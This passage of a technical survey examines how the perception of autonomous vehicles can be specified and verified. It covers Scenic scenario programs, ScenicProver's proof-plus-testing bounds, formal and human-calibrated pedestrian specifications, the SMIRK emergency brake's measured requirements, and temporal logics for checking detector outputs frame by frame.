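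### Describing scenarios in Scenic

Falsification needs traffic situations to test. *Scenic* (2018), by Daniel Fremont and colleagues including Dreossi and Seshia, presents a programming language for describing them. A Scenic program describes a probability distribution over scenes, and each run draws one scene from it. For example, an engineer could specify that a van is parked 20 to 40 m ahead, that a pedestrian walks out from behind it at 1 to 2 m/s, and that the car approaches at 30 to 50 km/h. One run might produce a slow pedestrian and a fast car, and the next a fast pedestrian and a slow car.

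Every script has an object called "ego", and the scenario unfolds from its point of view. The language resembles Python but has extra operators for spatial relationships. Users can choose ready-made behaviours, such as following a lane or avoiding collisions, or write their own. *David vs. Goliath* (2025), which compares language models that write such scripts, gives an example of a single script for a Volkswagen van and a Toyota Prius that produces four different simulations in the driving simulator CARLA. The Scenic programs in the benchmark by Chang and colleagues also give ranges for properties of the ego vehicle, such as target speed and braking force.

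The usual industry format for scenarios is OpenSCENARIO. Its 1.x versions describe one fully determined scenario at a time, and version 2.0 added constraints. *VAST* (2026), a set of tools for testing the open-source driving software Autoware, uses Scenic instead because probability distributions are a core part of the language. Scenic also has hard constraints, which every scene must satisfy, and soft constraints, which need to hold only with a given probability.

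Seshia's group combined Scenic with VerifAI, a tool that searches the described scenes for violations. *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (2021) lists uses of VerifAI, including debugging and retraining an aircraft taxiing system and evaluating a complete autopilot.

### Proving part of the problem and testing the rest

Falsification can find a crash, but it doesn't show a regulator how often crashes happen. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines simulations, formal proofs and stated assumptions into one lower bound on the probability that a system meets its specification. Its developers include Seshia and Fremont.

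Their main case study is again an emergency brake. The car must always stay more than 5 m behind the car in front. Vin and colleagues divide the system into three components and give each one a contract, which is a promise that the component will behave in a certain way if certain assumptions hold:

- The perception system reports the distance to the car in front to within 0.1 m.
- The control system brakes fully if the reported distance is below a danger threshold.
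- Full braking reduces the car's speed by a fixed amount at each time step, or stops it.

They proved in Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that a car whose components meet these contracts keeps its distance. They also proved the control contract. For the brakes, they assumed a probability of at least 99%, reasoning that a manufacturer could establish this figure by separate tests.

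The perception system has a radar, a laser and a camera with a learned component, and it reports the median of their three distance readings. Vin and colleagues assume that the manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate to within 0.1 m if the car in front is at least 1.8 m wide, and the laser to within 0.1 m if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. If the car in front is wide enough and the weather is clear, the radar and laser readings are both accurate. The median lies between those two readings or equals one of them, so it is also within 0.1 m of the true distance, however wrong the camera is.

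This proof covers 35% of the scenes in the Scenic program, so the tool can devote all its testing to the other 65%. The table compares the results with those of an analysis that tests perception across all the scenes. Both analyses ran for eight hours.

| Lower bound on the probability | Testing all scenes | Proof for 35%, testing for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Perception is accurate | 92.55% | 95.59% |
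| Brakes work as specified (assumed) | 99% | 99% |
| Car keeps its distance | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The last row subtracts the possible failures of perception and brakes from 100%. In the right column, for example, these are 4.41% and 1%, which leaves 94.59%. Both figures in the last row have a confidence of 99.8%. With the proof, Vin and colleagues could show more after 15 minutes than after eight hours without it.

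The tool simulated about 3,600 usable scenes in each analysis, but in the second it could also count nearly 1,900 others as successes without simulating them, so the higher figure does not mean that the car became safer. The two results are also hard to reconcile. If the sensor guarantees held in the simulator, every perception failure would be in the 65% of scenes that the proof doesn't cover, and both analyses should find about the same overall failure rate. The published counts give 6.1% for the first analysis and 3.6% for the second, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance. This may be because the simulated sensors sometimes broke the guarantees that the proof assumes, in which case 94.59% would be too high.

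The case study also involves less perception than its component diagram suggests, because the simulated sensors simply add an error to the true distance and the camera component never processes an image. Vin and colleagues describe the study as simplified and leave a larger industrial one for future work.

They wrote the proofs for the brake by hand, which took considerable time. For a second case study of similar complexity, about a drone flying along a wall, they used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant, which wrote the proofs in a few minutes. Lean checked these proofs, so a mistake by the assistant could not have produced a false theorem. If proofs become this quick to write, most of the remaining work will be deciding what to prove and which assumptions to accept.

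### The environment still needs a model

Specifying the whole car removes the detector from Φ, but a proof or test still needs E, the model of everything around the car. The 94.59% in the braking study applies only to scenes generated by one Scenic program. A program with more snow or more narrow vehicles would give a different figure. Scenic makes these choices explicit, so other engineers can examine them, but it provides no data on how often pedestrians really walk out from behind vans.

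The contract for the whole car also assumes limits on the speed of the car in front and on how quickly that speed changes. If the car in front brakes harder than the assumed limit, the assumption is false and the contract counts as satisfied even if the cars collide. The motion rules have the same gap when a pedestrian runs faster than the assumed maximum.

Seshia and colleagues reply with introspective environment modelling. Engineers start from the car and ask which assumptions about its surroundings would be enough for it to meet its specification. They should look for the weakest assumptions that the car can check while driving, so that it can react when one fails. The later revision adds that engineers should use probabilities where they can estimate them reliably, and otherwise allow any behaviour within stated bounds.

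This works only for assumptions that the car's sensors can check. A car can measure how hard the vehicle in front is braking, but it can't confirm that nobody is standing behind a parked van. Seshia and colleagues acknowledge that the method is at an early stage. In 2017 they reported that extracting checkable assumptions was feasible in "simple cases", and they changed this to "very simple cases" in the later revision.

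### Outside the simulator, nobody has the true distance

The specification concerns the actual distance between the car and other objects. A simulator can calculate this distance exactly, but a car on the road must estimate it from sensor data. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the car will calculate its minimum distance from only the objects it detected and find no violation, even as it hits the person. A car that checks the specification while driving therefore depends on the detector, even though the specification doesn't mention it. The 2017 version states that the requirement determines a set of sensors that the car must use to check its own compliance.

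One response is to test on a track. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a method in which engineers write a scenario in Scenic, use VerifAI to search for violations in simulation, and select some of the simulated cases to repeat with a real car and a pedestrian dummy. They then compare the simulated and real runs. On a track, the testers control where the dummy is and can measure its distance independently of the car's perception, which is rarely possible on a public street. A track test can therefore show whether the simulator accurately predicted the real runs for the selected cases. It provides less evidence about cases the engineers didn't select, or about people who don't look or move like the dummy.

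Another response, recommended by Seshia and colleagues, is to combine verification during design with checks during driving, so that a simpler, formally verified backup can take over from a complex component when it fails. The backup helps only if the car detects the failure. *ScenicProver* does not yet address the difference between simulation and reality, and Vin and colleagues state that their test results are valid only for the simulated system.

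### A collision does not identify the faulty part

When a car violates a system-level specification, engineers know that it failed but not why. The detector may have missed the pedestrian, the planner may have reacted late, or the brakes may have been weak. Seshia and colleagues suggest using existing methods for locating faults, including counterfactual reasoning (changing one thing and checking whether the failure still happens).

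Dreossi and colleagues did something like this. In one of their simulated crashes, the car started at 27 mph, 45 m from an obstacle in the middle of the road. They moved the obstacle to the right, where AlexNet should recognise it, and reran the simulation with the same speed and distance. The robustness rose from −23.86 to 9.09, which means the car stopped in time.

This is good evidence that the missed picture contributed to the crash, but it doesn't show that the network is the part to fix. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs only about 12 m to stop from 27 mph, and the radar has a range of 30 m. A brake that responded earlier or harder to the radar would probably also have prevented the crash. When several changes would each prevent a failure, counterfactual reasoning cannot determine which one the engineers should make. They can say that one component was at fault only if they specified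 beforehand what it should do.

### Proof by parts needs specifications of the parts

Falsification can treat the car as a single unit, but a proof covering every possible picture is far too large to do that way. Engineers therefore divide the system into components, prove something about each one, and combine the results. Each component then needs its own specification, including the detector, even though specifying the whole braking system was supposed to make a detector specification unnecessary. The later revision lists this as an open problem and calls it "particularly vexing" for systems with learned components.

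Seshia and colleagues answer that the detector's specification can be partial, and that engineers can derive it from the specification of the whole car. They cite compositional falsification as an example. In the experiment with the stationary vehicle, the detector's answers matter only in the region of uncertainty, so a derived specification could require it to recognise the vehicle there and allow any answer elsewhere. This is much less demanding than requiring it to recognise every vehicle in every picture. However, the derived specification depends on the rest of the car, so engineers have to derive it again if they install weaker brakes or a radar with a shorter range, even if the detector hasn't changed.

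A specification derived only from a minimum distance also allows false alarms. A detector that reports an obstacle in every picture would satisfy it, and the car would hardly move. Engineers therefore need a second requirement, that the car as a whole makes progress. Vin and colleagues include such a requirement in their drone study, where the drone must keep clear of the wall but also approach it whenever it is far enough away.

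The braking study gives an example of a usable specification for perception, a maximum error of 0.1 m. This limit is precise, and engineers can test it without defining what a car looks like because the simulation designates one object as the car in front. On a street full of people, the specification would also have to define which objects the perception system must report.

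## Saying what a pedestrian is: definitions, simulators and measured requirements

To specify which objects a perception system must report, engineers need some account of what a pedestrian is. They can write a definition in logic, or work in a simulator, whose programmers have already decided which figures are pedestrians. They can also let people judge what counts as a pedestrian and specify in numbers how well the detector must perform.

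### Legs, a torso and a head

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for the safety of electronics and software, assumes that every software component has a complete specification. Developers refine the requirements for the car step by step into requirements for each component, then check each component against its own. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) checked which of the standard's software rules still work for a component that learns from examples. Without a specification, developers can apply only about half of the standard's verification and testing methods, when each method is weighted by how strongly the standard recommends it.

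A specification applies to every possible picture, including those nobody has taken. The training pictures can't replace it, because there are finitely many of them and nobody can be sure they are representative.

Salay and Czarnecki first advise developers to avoid the word "pedestrian" where they can, as Tuncali and colleagues did by forbidding contact with any object. Developers could program the requirement "detect obstacles within 10 meters" with laser scanners, radar and ordinary signal processing. But detecting obstacles is not enough if a car must hit one of two and has to know which is a person. A car should also plan more cautiously around a person, whose next movement depends on unknown intentions, than around an object whose movement depends only on physics.

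Where developers do need the category, Salay and Czarnecki propose partial specifications, which are constraints that every correct answer must satisfy but that don't settle the answer for every picture. For a detector that answers yes or no, a partial specification can consist of sufficient and necessary conditions. The detector must answer yes if a picture meets a sufficient condition, and no if it fails a necessary one.

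Salay and Czarnecki's example of a sufficient condition, Ped1, is that the object has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected, and is standing. Someone in a wheelchair or with one arm doesn't fit this description, which is acceptable because a sufficient condition doesn't have to cover every pedestrian. Their example of a necessary condition, Ped2, is that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 m) tall. A detector can use it to rule out a lorry, but not a postbox. They add "with high likelihood" to both conditions. This qualifier is needed because a mannequin can satisfy Ped1 and a person on stilts can fail Ped2.

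They also write Ped1 as a formula:

Ped1(I) ≡ Object(I) ∧ ∃ l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ I: Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′

In words, the picture I shows an object and contains two different legs, a torso, two different arms and a head, and the parts are connected. The formula is slightly weaker than the English because it leaves out the standing posture and omits the head, h, from the list of connected parts. A headless body beside a detached head would therefore satisfy it.

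Those slips are easy to repair, but a computer that receives an array of pixels still can't evaluate Leg(l) until somebody defines a leg, and nobody has a formula for what a leg looks like to a camera. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem, after a related problem in cognitive science about how symbols get their meaning. Ped1 defines one concept that has no formal definition in terms of four others that also lack one, and defining a leg by its thigh, knee and foot would only add more.

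Ped2 largely avoids the problem because a laser scanner can measure height, but it excludes very few objects. It is still useful as a backup when the learned detector reports a pedestrian with low confidence, since the car can then treat anything under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki consider this rule unrealistic to apply to every object all the time, but reasonable for the doubtful ones.

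For richer conditions, Salay and Czarnecki suggest broadening what counts as a specification language to include models such as the deformable part model. This describes a body as a set of parts with flexible connections, and software can check whether the pixels of a picture fit it. Developers train part of the model on examples, but Salay and Czarnecki accept it as a specification because a person can examine it and understand which shapes it covers. However, the specification then depends on examples, as the detector does. If the examples include nobody in a wheelchair, the specification and the detector may both leave wheelchair users out.

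No set of conditions will cover every pedestrian, so Salay and Czarnecki require a second document alongside the partial specification. It states what the training and test pictures must contain, with more pictures of situations where an error would be most dangerous.

### Letting a simulator define the pedestrian

The grounding problem disappears if the pictures come from a program that knows what it has drawn. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, use this to state a requirement for perception that a computer could in principle prove. They begin with the requirement not to run over pedestrians and split it in two: the car detects all pedestrians, and it avoids all the pedestrians it has detected. The motion rules deal with avoidance. A requirement for detection would have to start with "for every image x that contains pedestrians", and Girard-Satabin and colleagues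 show how far one gets with that:

∀x ∈ ?, Φ?(f(x))

Here f is the software, f(x) its output for image x, and Φ the property that the output should have. The question mark after "∈" stands for the set of images. Any array of pixel values counts as an image, but most are noise, and no formula picks out the ones that show a street. The question mark after Φ stands for the property. To state that the software has found everybody in x, we need to know how many people x shows and where they are, and a program that could work this out from any image without mistakes would already be a perfect detector.

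In a simulator, each image comes from a list of settings, and these include the pedestrians. The requirement then becomes:

∀s ∈ S, Φ(s, p(g(s)))

- s is one complete list of settings, such as the shape of the road, the weather, and the number and positions of the pedestrians.
- S is the set of all settings that the simulator accepts.
- g is the simulator, so g(s) is the image it draws from s.
- p is the perception software, which receives only the image and not the settings.
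- Φ compares the output of p with s, which contains the right answer.

In the simplest version of Φ, the perception software must recover the settings exactly, so p(g(s)) = s. Girard-Satabin and colleagues also give a version with a tolerance, ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε, and let engineers ignore settings that don't matter for driving, such as decoration. A proof of this formula would cover every image the simulator could produce, whereas tests on scenes sampled from a Scenic program cover only those scenes. Engineers could also reuse the perception proof if the car moved to a country with different traffic rules, though they would have to redo the proof about planning.

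Hidden pedestrians can make the formula impossible to satisfy. Suppose a person stands behind a van in s₁, nobody does in s₂, and the two images are identical. The perception software can give only one answer for that image. If the answer is within ε of both settings, the settings can differ by at most 2ε. So either ε is large enough for a whole missing person to count as a small error, or no detector can satisfy the formula. Girard-Satabin and colleagues observe that, with a tolerance, different settings don't have to produce different images, but this is true only if settings that look alike are also close together. Engineers could repair the formula by restricting it to visible pedestrians, but they would then have to decide how many pixels of a person make that person visible.

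Their experiment is far simpler than a street. The simulator is a Python script that draws a black square with some white pixels, each representing an obstacle. The bottom half of the square is the danger zone. A small neural network must output "change direction" if the danger zone contains at least one white pixel, and "no change" otherwise. A tool called ONNX2SMT translates the trained network into a logical formula. General-purpose solvers, which are programs that look for values that make a formula true, then search for an image that the network misclassifies. If a solver proves that no such image exists, the network classifies every image the script can draw correctly.

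*Formal proofs of neural networks trained with simulators*, a project web page from the French computer science laboratory LRI, lists networks "trained and proved" on images of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 pixels. The largest images have 49 black or white pixels, which can form about 563 trillion different images. Testing a million of them per second would take nearly 18 years, so exhaustive testing could not practically have established what the proof did for images of that size.

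However, the experiment did not need the simulator, because "a white pixel in the bottom half" is already a formal definition of a dangerous obstacle, as Girard-Satabin and colleagues acknowledge. The hard step is writing a realistic simulator in logic so that a solver can reason about it, and they left that for later work. Such a simulator may have thousands or millions of settings. *Trusted AI* (2020), an announcement by the French research institute CEA List, describes the tests as a proof of concept on a purpose-built, scaled-down simulator, with validation on a full-scale system as the next stage.

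Even a complete proof on a realistic simulator would cover only simulated pedestrians, because in the formula a pedestrian is whatever g draws when s contains a pedestrian. This definition is precise, but it depends on the people who modelled the figures. If they modelled nobody in a wheelchair and nobody carrying a large box, the theorem covers neither. Girard-Satabin and colleagues therefore require the images to be realistic and varied enough for the network to work outside the simulator. They state both conditions only in English. A formal statement of realism would need a description of the images that real streets produce, which the first question mark stood for. They also suggest proving one perception system against several simulators. That would make the network less likely to rely on one program's way of drawing people, but the proofs still wouldn't cover real pedestrians.

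### If people can still recognise it

Salay and Czarnecki describe another kind of partial specification that needs no definition of a pedestrian and works with real photographs. An invariant is a change to the picture that must not change the detector's answer:

F(T(I)) = F(I)

F is the detector, I is the picture and T is the change. For example, if the detector finds a pedestrian in a photograph, it must still find one after software adds snow to the photograph. Another of their examples shifts the picture's contents one pixel to the right. Taken literally, this requirement is too strong. No single shift may change the detector's answer, so it must still answer yes after repeated shifts have moved the pedestrian out of the picture. Enough snow would also hide the pedestrian. An invariant therefore needs a limit on how large the change may be.

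Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, set this limit by experiment. Their principle is that if a change to a picture doesn't affect people's judgement of it, it shouldn't affect the software's either. The same brightness setting may make objects easier to recognise in a dark photograph but harder in a bright one, so they needed a common scale for different changes. Their scale, Δv, runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 if people can't notice the change or if the change improves the picture. Otherwise it is one minus a standard measure of how much visual information the picture has kept.

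Hu and colleagues tested eight image changes, including frost, blur, brightness, contrast and random noise, each matching an entry in a published checklist of hazards for computer vision. About 2,000 people recruited online viewed pictures for a fifth of a second each and said whether each showed a car. Five people judged every picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. This produced 80,000 judgements for the main set of photographs, which came from ImageNet. The researchers then sorted the altered pictures by Δv and looked for the point where people became significantly less accurate than on the originals.

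For frost, this point was 0.84. The resulting requirement, which a computer can test, is that the software must be at least as accurate on pictures with frost up to Δv = 0.84 as on the originals. Under a related consistency requirement, the software must keep its original answer, up to a limit of 0.91 for frost, as often as it does when the change is barely noticeable. Engineers can check consistency on unlabelled pictures because the test only compares the software's answers with each other.

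Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. The size of the shortfall varied widely. CIFAR-10 is a collection of very small, blurry pictures.

| Classifier | Pictures | Change | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | Random noise | 99.53% | 99.08% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | Frost | 99.57% | 99.07% |
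| Standard | CIFAR-10 | Compression | 99.52% | 93.59% |
| RLAT | CIFAR-10 | Contrast | 99.36% | 91.33% |

The losses of six and eight percentage points on CIFAR-10 are clear failures. The ImageNet result is harder to interpret, because a classifier fails the test unless the data show with 95% confidence that it meets the requirement. In the row for random noise, the difference between the two accuracies has a standard deviation of 0.61 percentage points. With that much sampling noise, ResNet50 could have passed only by scoring about one point higher on the noisy pictures than on the originals, which is more than 100%. The ImageNet classifiers lost at most about half a point, so their failure may reflect the strictness of the test more than weakness in the classifiers. All 13 classifiers date from 2022 or earlier, and the results don't show how current ones would do.

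Both requirements only compare the software's results on altered pictures with its results on the originals. Hu and colleagues illustrate their definition with a classifier that satisfies the accuracy requirement even though it is right about only one in three original pictures and one in three altered ones. A classifier that always answers "no car" also satisfies it. Engineers who use these requirements therefore also need a minimum detection rate.

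The participants in the experiment looked for cars, so a carmaker can't simply reuse the limits for pedestrians. The limits differ even between image datasets, and the accuracy limit for frost is 0.84 on ImageNet but 0.61 on CIFAR-10. A carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with pedestrians in pictures from its own cameras. This seems feasible, since Hu and colleagues estimate about 1,000 seconds of viewing time for each type of change. The limits may also be too lenient, because the participants had much less time to look than a driver usually has, and with more time they would probably have tolerated larger changes.

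Human eyesight is also a questionable standard at night. A driver may not notice someone in dark clothing on an unlit road, and a requirement based on human performance would let the camera software miss that person too, even if a better camera could have captured them. The Δv scale covers only picture quality, so it gives no limit for a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked car, which is a common situation.

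### SMIRK, an emergency brake with published numbers

Few companies publish the numerical requirements for their detectors. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians, partly so that other researchers could study a complete example. They published its code and its safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. SMIRK runs only in a commercial driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

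The requirement for the vehicle is that SMIRK starts emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" rules out missing a pedestrian, and the "only if" rules out "ghost braking", which means braking hard for something that is not a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues consider ghost braking potentially fatal too, and point out that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed but can do almost nothing about sudden braking.

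"Imminent" means that the radar has found an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds if both keep their speed and direction. The system then passes the latest camera picture to YOLOv5s, a small off-the-shelf detector, to determine whether the object is a pedestrian. If YOLOv5s reports one, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether that part of the picture resembles the training data. A last check applies a few simple rules. One is that pedestrians don't fly, which is a necessary condition of the kind that Salay and Czarnecki proposed.

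Borg and colleagues derived numerical requirements for these components from the vehicle requirement. The table lists the main ones, with results from a test on 208,884 images not used in training. Engineers from a different company in the project ran the test.

| Requirement | Limit | YOLOv5s alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
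| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 pictures within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Sequences of five pictures with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm, and its largest error was 12.8 cm. It had to process at least ten pictures per second, and the slowest took 52 milliseconds.

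Neither version of the detector that Borg and colleagues tested meets all the requirements as written. They conclude that YOLOv5s with the anomaly detector meets every requirement, and it does meet the limits they tested. But the test allowed two or more misses in 3% of sequences, while the specification allows only 1%. The combined system had two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences, so it fails the written requirement. YOLOv5s alone easily meets that requirement, but it makes twice as many false detections as the specification permits.

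The detection rate is the number of correct detections divided by the total number of pictures, including the few that contain no pedestrian. If only pictures with a pedestrian are counted, the combined system's detection rate within 80 m is 98.0%. A detection counts as correct only if the detector's box and the true box overlap by at least half of their combined area, so a "false detection" can be a correctly identified object whose box fits poorly. For the YOLOv5s detector alone, about half of the false detections were pyramids. The rest were children whose boxes didn't fit well enough, and braking for them would have been right.

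### Which pedestrians SMIRK misses

"Pedestrian" has an exact meaning in SMIRK, as it does in *CAMUS*. A pedestrian is one of eight figures from the simulator's catalogue: six adults in casual or business clothes, a boy, and a male construction worker. They are always upright and move in a straight line at constant speed. The specification excludes people who sit or lie on the road, and limits the system to clear days on rural roads, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The objects that SMIRK must not brake for are spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. SMIRK never braked for any of these in the full simulations, but this is little evidence of how it would respond to a dog, a bush or a road sign.

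The specification requires the detector to work whatever the pedestrian's size or appearance, but sets no separate numerical requirements for different groups. Borg and colleagues did report results by group, which show a side effect of the anomaly detector. They trained the system on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, then tested it on a businesswoman, the boy and the construction worker.

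| Figure | Missed by YOLOv5s alone | Missed with anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 |
| Boy | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

Each figure appears in about 67,600 pictures. The anomaly detector caused 2,762 additional misses, and 92% of them were of the construction worker, presumably because his clothes looked too different from those in the training pictures. The anomaly detector is required to reject false detections that don't resemble the training data. But the software can't determine in advance which detections are false, and an unfamiliar pedestrian can look as anomalous as a traffic cone.

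SMIRK still detected the construction worker in 96% of the pictures, so the overall detection rate stayed above the required minimum. However, once the anomaly detector rejects an object, SMIRK keeps it rejected, whatever later pictures show. One wrong rejection could therefore prevent the car from braking for him at all. We can't tell from a percentage of pictures how many encounters would end that way. The construction worker appeared in four of the full simulations, and the car stopped in time in all four.

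Most misses of the boy were beyond 80 m, where the requirements no longer apply. Within 80 m, the combined system found him 99.4% of the time. It did much worse with people at the edge of the picture, who were entering or leaving the camera's view. It missed 22% of them, about three times the 7% that the specification allows on average within 50 m. There were only about 1,000 such pictures, so they hardly affect the average. Such cases matter more on a real road, because someone who steps out from the side close to the car is likely to appear first at the edge of the picture.

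### From detection rates back to collisions

Borg and colleagues took the 93% in their specification from an example in a published guide to safety cases for machine learning, and adapted most of the other limits from earlier work on pedestrian detection. They then checked by simulation that the complete braking system worked. But they did not calculate the limits from the vehicle requirement, so they have not shown that a 7% miss rate is low enough to prevent collisions, or that 8% would be too high.

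The answer would depend on how the misses are distributed. Two detectors could both have a miss rate of about 7%. The first misses one picture in fourteen at random, so in most encounters the car will start braking a tenth of a second late at worst. The second misses one person in fourteen in every picture of that person, so the car will run them over. The requirement about sequences is meant to distinguish these detectors, and a limit of 1% would exclude the second. But even that limit would allow a detector to miss one person in a hundred completely.

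To test the complete braking system in simulation, Borg and colleagues varied the pedestrian figures, speeds, distances and directions. They chose 25 of the 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of values occurred at least once. Each of the 25 would have ended in a collision without emergency braking. SMIRK began braking in all 25 as soon as the radar indicated a collision less than four seconds away, and the car avoided the pedestrian in 23.

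In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started only 15 m ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h, which had slowed to 11 km/h by the time it hit the pedestrian. In the other, a woman started 20 m ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, which hit her at almost full speed. Both runs count as successes because the requirement is to start braking, not to avoid the collision. This is reasonable insofar as no car could have stopped in time for the running woman.

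Even so, the speed of that impact is surprising, because a car braking at 6 m/s² from the start of the run would have hit her at about 29 km/h. Either the radar took some time to report her or the simulated brakes took some time to act. The detector's requirements would not reveal such a delay, because they apply only to objects that the radar has already reported. They also don't cover a pedestrian whom the radar never reports, even though the car would not brake for that person.

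## Logics for checking what perception reports over time

Engineers can't count a detector's misses on a real street as Borg and colleagues did in a simulator, but they can compare its outputs from one picture to the next. A camera may take 25 pictures a second, and nobody gets on a bicycle or vanishes in a twenty-fifth of a second. If the detector reports that someone did, it is probably wrong. Engineers can make this check without defining a pedestrian or knowing who was really there.

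### Rules for a list that keeps changing

STL is awkward for this purpose because an STL formula refers to a fixed set of measured quantities, while a detector produces a new list of objects for each picture, or frame, and the list's length changes as people come and go. *Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles Using Quality Temporal Logic* (Dokhanchi, Amor and colleagues, 2018) introduced timed quality temporal logic (TQTL) for such lists. A TQTL formula can require a condition to hold for every object in a frame or for at least one. The condition can use an object's class (such as "pedestrian"), the detector's confidence in that class, and an identity number. A separate program, the tracker, assigns these numbers so that a person keeps the same one from frame to frame.

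Skysong Innovations, which licenses inventions from Arizona State University, gives a simple example of such a rule. If the detector labels an object as a cyclist with more than 70% confidence, that confidence must not fall below 60% in the next five frames.

*PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a program that checks rules like this while the perception software is running. One rule is that if an object has a confidence above 0.8 and is not near the edge of the picture, it must also have been in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7. Objects near the edge are exempt because they may be entering or leaving the camera's view.

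This rule looks backwards, so the program can apply it as soon as a frame arrives. However, an object that has just vanished is no longer on the list, and the rule catches the gap only if the object comes back. Turned round to look forwards, and restricted to pedestrians, the rule becomes:

G ∀p. ( C(p) = pedestrian ∧ P(p) > 0.8 ∧ Inside(p) → ○ ∃q. ( q = p ∧ P(q) > 0.7 ) )

C is the class, P is the confidence, Inside means "not near the edge", and ○ means "in the next frame". Whenever perception reports a pedestrian with a confidence above 0.8 and not near the edge of the picture, the next frame must contain an object with the same identity number and a confidence above 0.7. Balakrishnan and colleagues don't derive either threshold from the requirements of the rest of the car.

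### A label that flickers

Suppose the tracker gives a pedestrian the number 7, and the detector reports the following over five frames. The last two columns compare the rule above with a stricter one that also requires C(q) = pedestrian in the part after ○.

| Frame | Class of object 7 | Confidence | Still detected in next frame? | Still a pedestrian in next frame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pedestrian | 0.86 | yes | yes |
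| 2 | pedestrian | 0.84 | yes | **no** |
| 3 | cyclist | 0.78 | rule does not apply | rule does not apply |
| 4 | pedestrian | 0.82 | yes | yes |
| 5 | pedestrian | 0.88 | no next frame | no next frame |

The first rule holds throughout, because it requires only that the detector keep reporting the object. The stricter rule fails at frame 2, and since it begins with "always", the whole recording violates it. The failure doesn't show which label is wrong, because the result would be the same if the person really were cycling and only the third frame were correct.

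One wrong label in five may do no harm, depending on how the planner uses the labels. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest that engineers who find such a rule too strict could require the right class in only four out of five frames, which this example would satisfy.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues also give a real example from KITTI, a widely used collection of driving recordings. They ran a detector called SqueezeDet on six frames, covering a fifth of a second, and required every object to keep the class it was first given. Object 2 broke this rule by changing from cyclist to pedestrian. It changed class four times over the six frames, but the coordinates suggest that only the first two were changes of label, and that the other two happened because the number 2 moved to a different, narrower box and back. They had assigned the identity numbers by hand, and they note that some objects are not tracked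 correctly. Either kind of error violates the formula, so an engineer still has to look at the frames to find out whether the classifier or the tracking was at fault.

### What the boxes add

Detectors usually draw a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object. TQTL can refer to the coordinates of a box, but it can't express how much two boxes overlap. Hekmatnejad and colleagues developed spatio-temporal perception logic (STPL) to express such relations. STPL treats each box as a set of points. A formula can take the intersection or union of several boxes, including boxes from different frames, and then test whether the result is empty or measure its area.

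STPL can forbid objects from "teleporting". One rule requires each detected car's box to overlap its earlier box by at least 10% of the area over three frames. STPL also works in three dimensions, where an engineer can require every box to contain at least one point measured by the laser scanner. That rule catches reported objects that no scanner data supports.

In three of the six frames in the KITTI example, a box labelled "pedestrian" lies entirely inside a box labelled "cyclist", so the detector may have reported one rider twice. An STPL rule could forbid such nested boxes, but a pedestrian walking behind a cyclist would also violate it.

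Spatial operators can also fix the rule about vanishing pedestrians, which fails when someone walks behind a parked van, even if the detector is working correctly. In a version by Hekmatnejad and colleagues, a confidently detected object that isn't near the edge of the picture may disappear only if its box overlapped the box of another object that could be hiding it.

Their rule for pedestrians is stricter. If the detector reports a pedestrian with a confidence above 0.8, then for the next second the object must remain a pedestrian, its confidence must stay above 0.7, and its box must not overlap any other box. Two people walking side by side could violate this rule, as could someone who leaves the camera's view within that second. The six KITTI frames satisfy it only because the detector reports no pedestrian in them with a confidence above 0.8.

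Engineers can use STPL to write down such decisions, but they still have to make them. CPS-VO's *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, a poster about the research project, lists some that remain open: whether perception has to track every vehicle in range of the laser scanner or only those visible to the camera, how many frames an object may stay misclassified, and how long perception should keep track of a hidden object.

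### How long the checks take

The STPL monitor works through a recording from the last frame to the first. For each part of the formula, it stores whether that part is true for each combination of objects. Because it works backwards, it has already processed all the later frames when it reaches a given frame.

The rule about hidden objects refers to as many as three objects at once, so doubling the number of objects in a frame from 20 to 40 raises the number of combinations from 20³ = 8,000 to 40³ = 64,000. Hekmatnejad and colleagues measured the effect of this growth on the rule for 25 frames, or one second of driving.

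| Most objects in a frame | Time to check 25 frames |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.06 s |
| 10 | 0.44 s |
| 20 | 2.4 s |
| 40 | 20 s |

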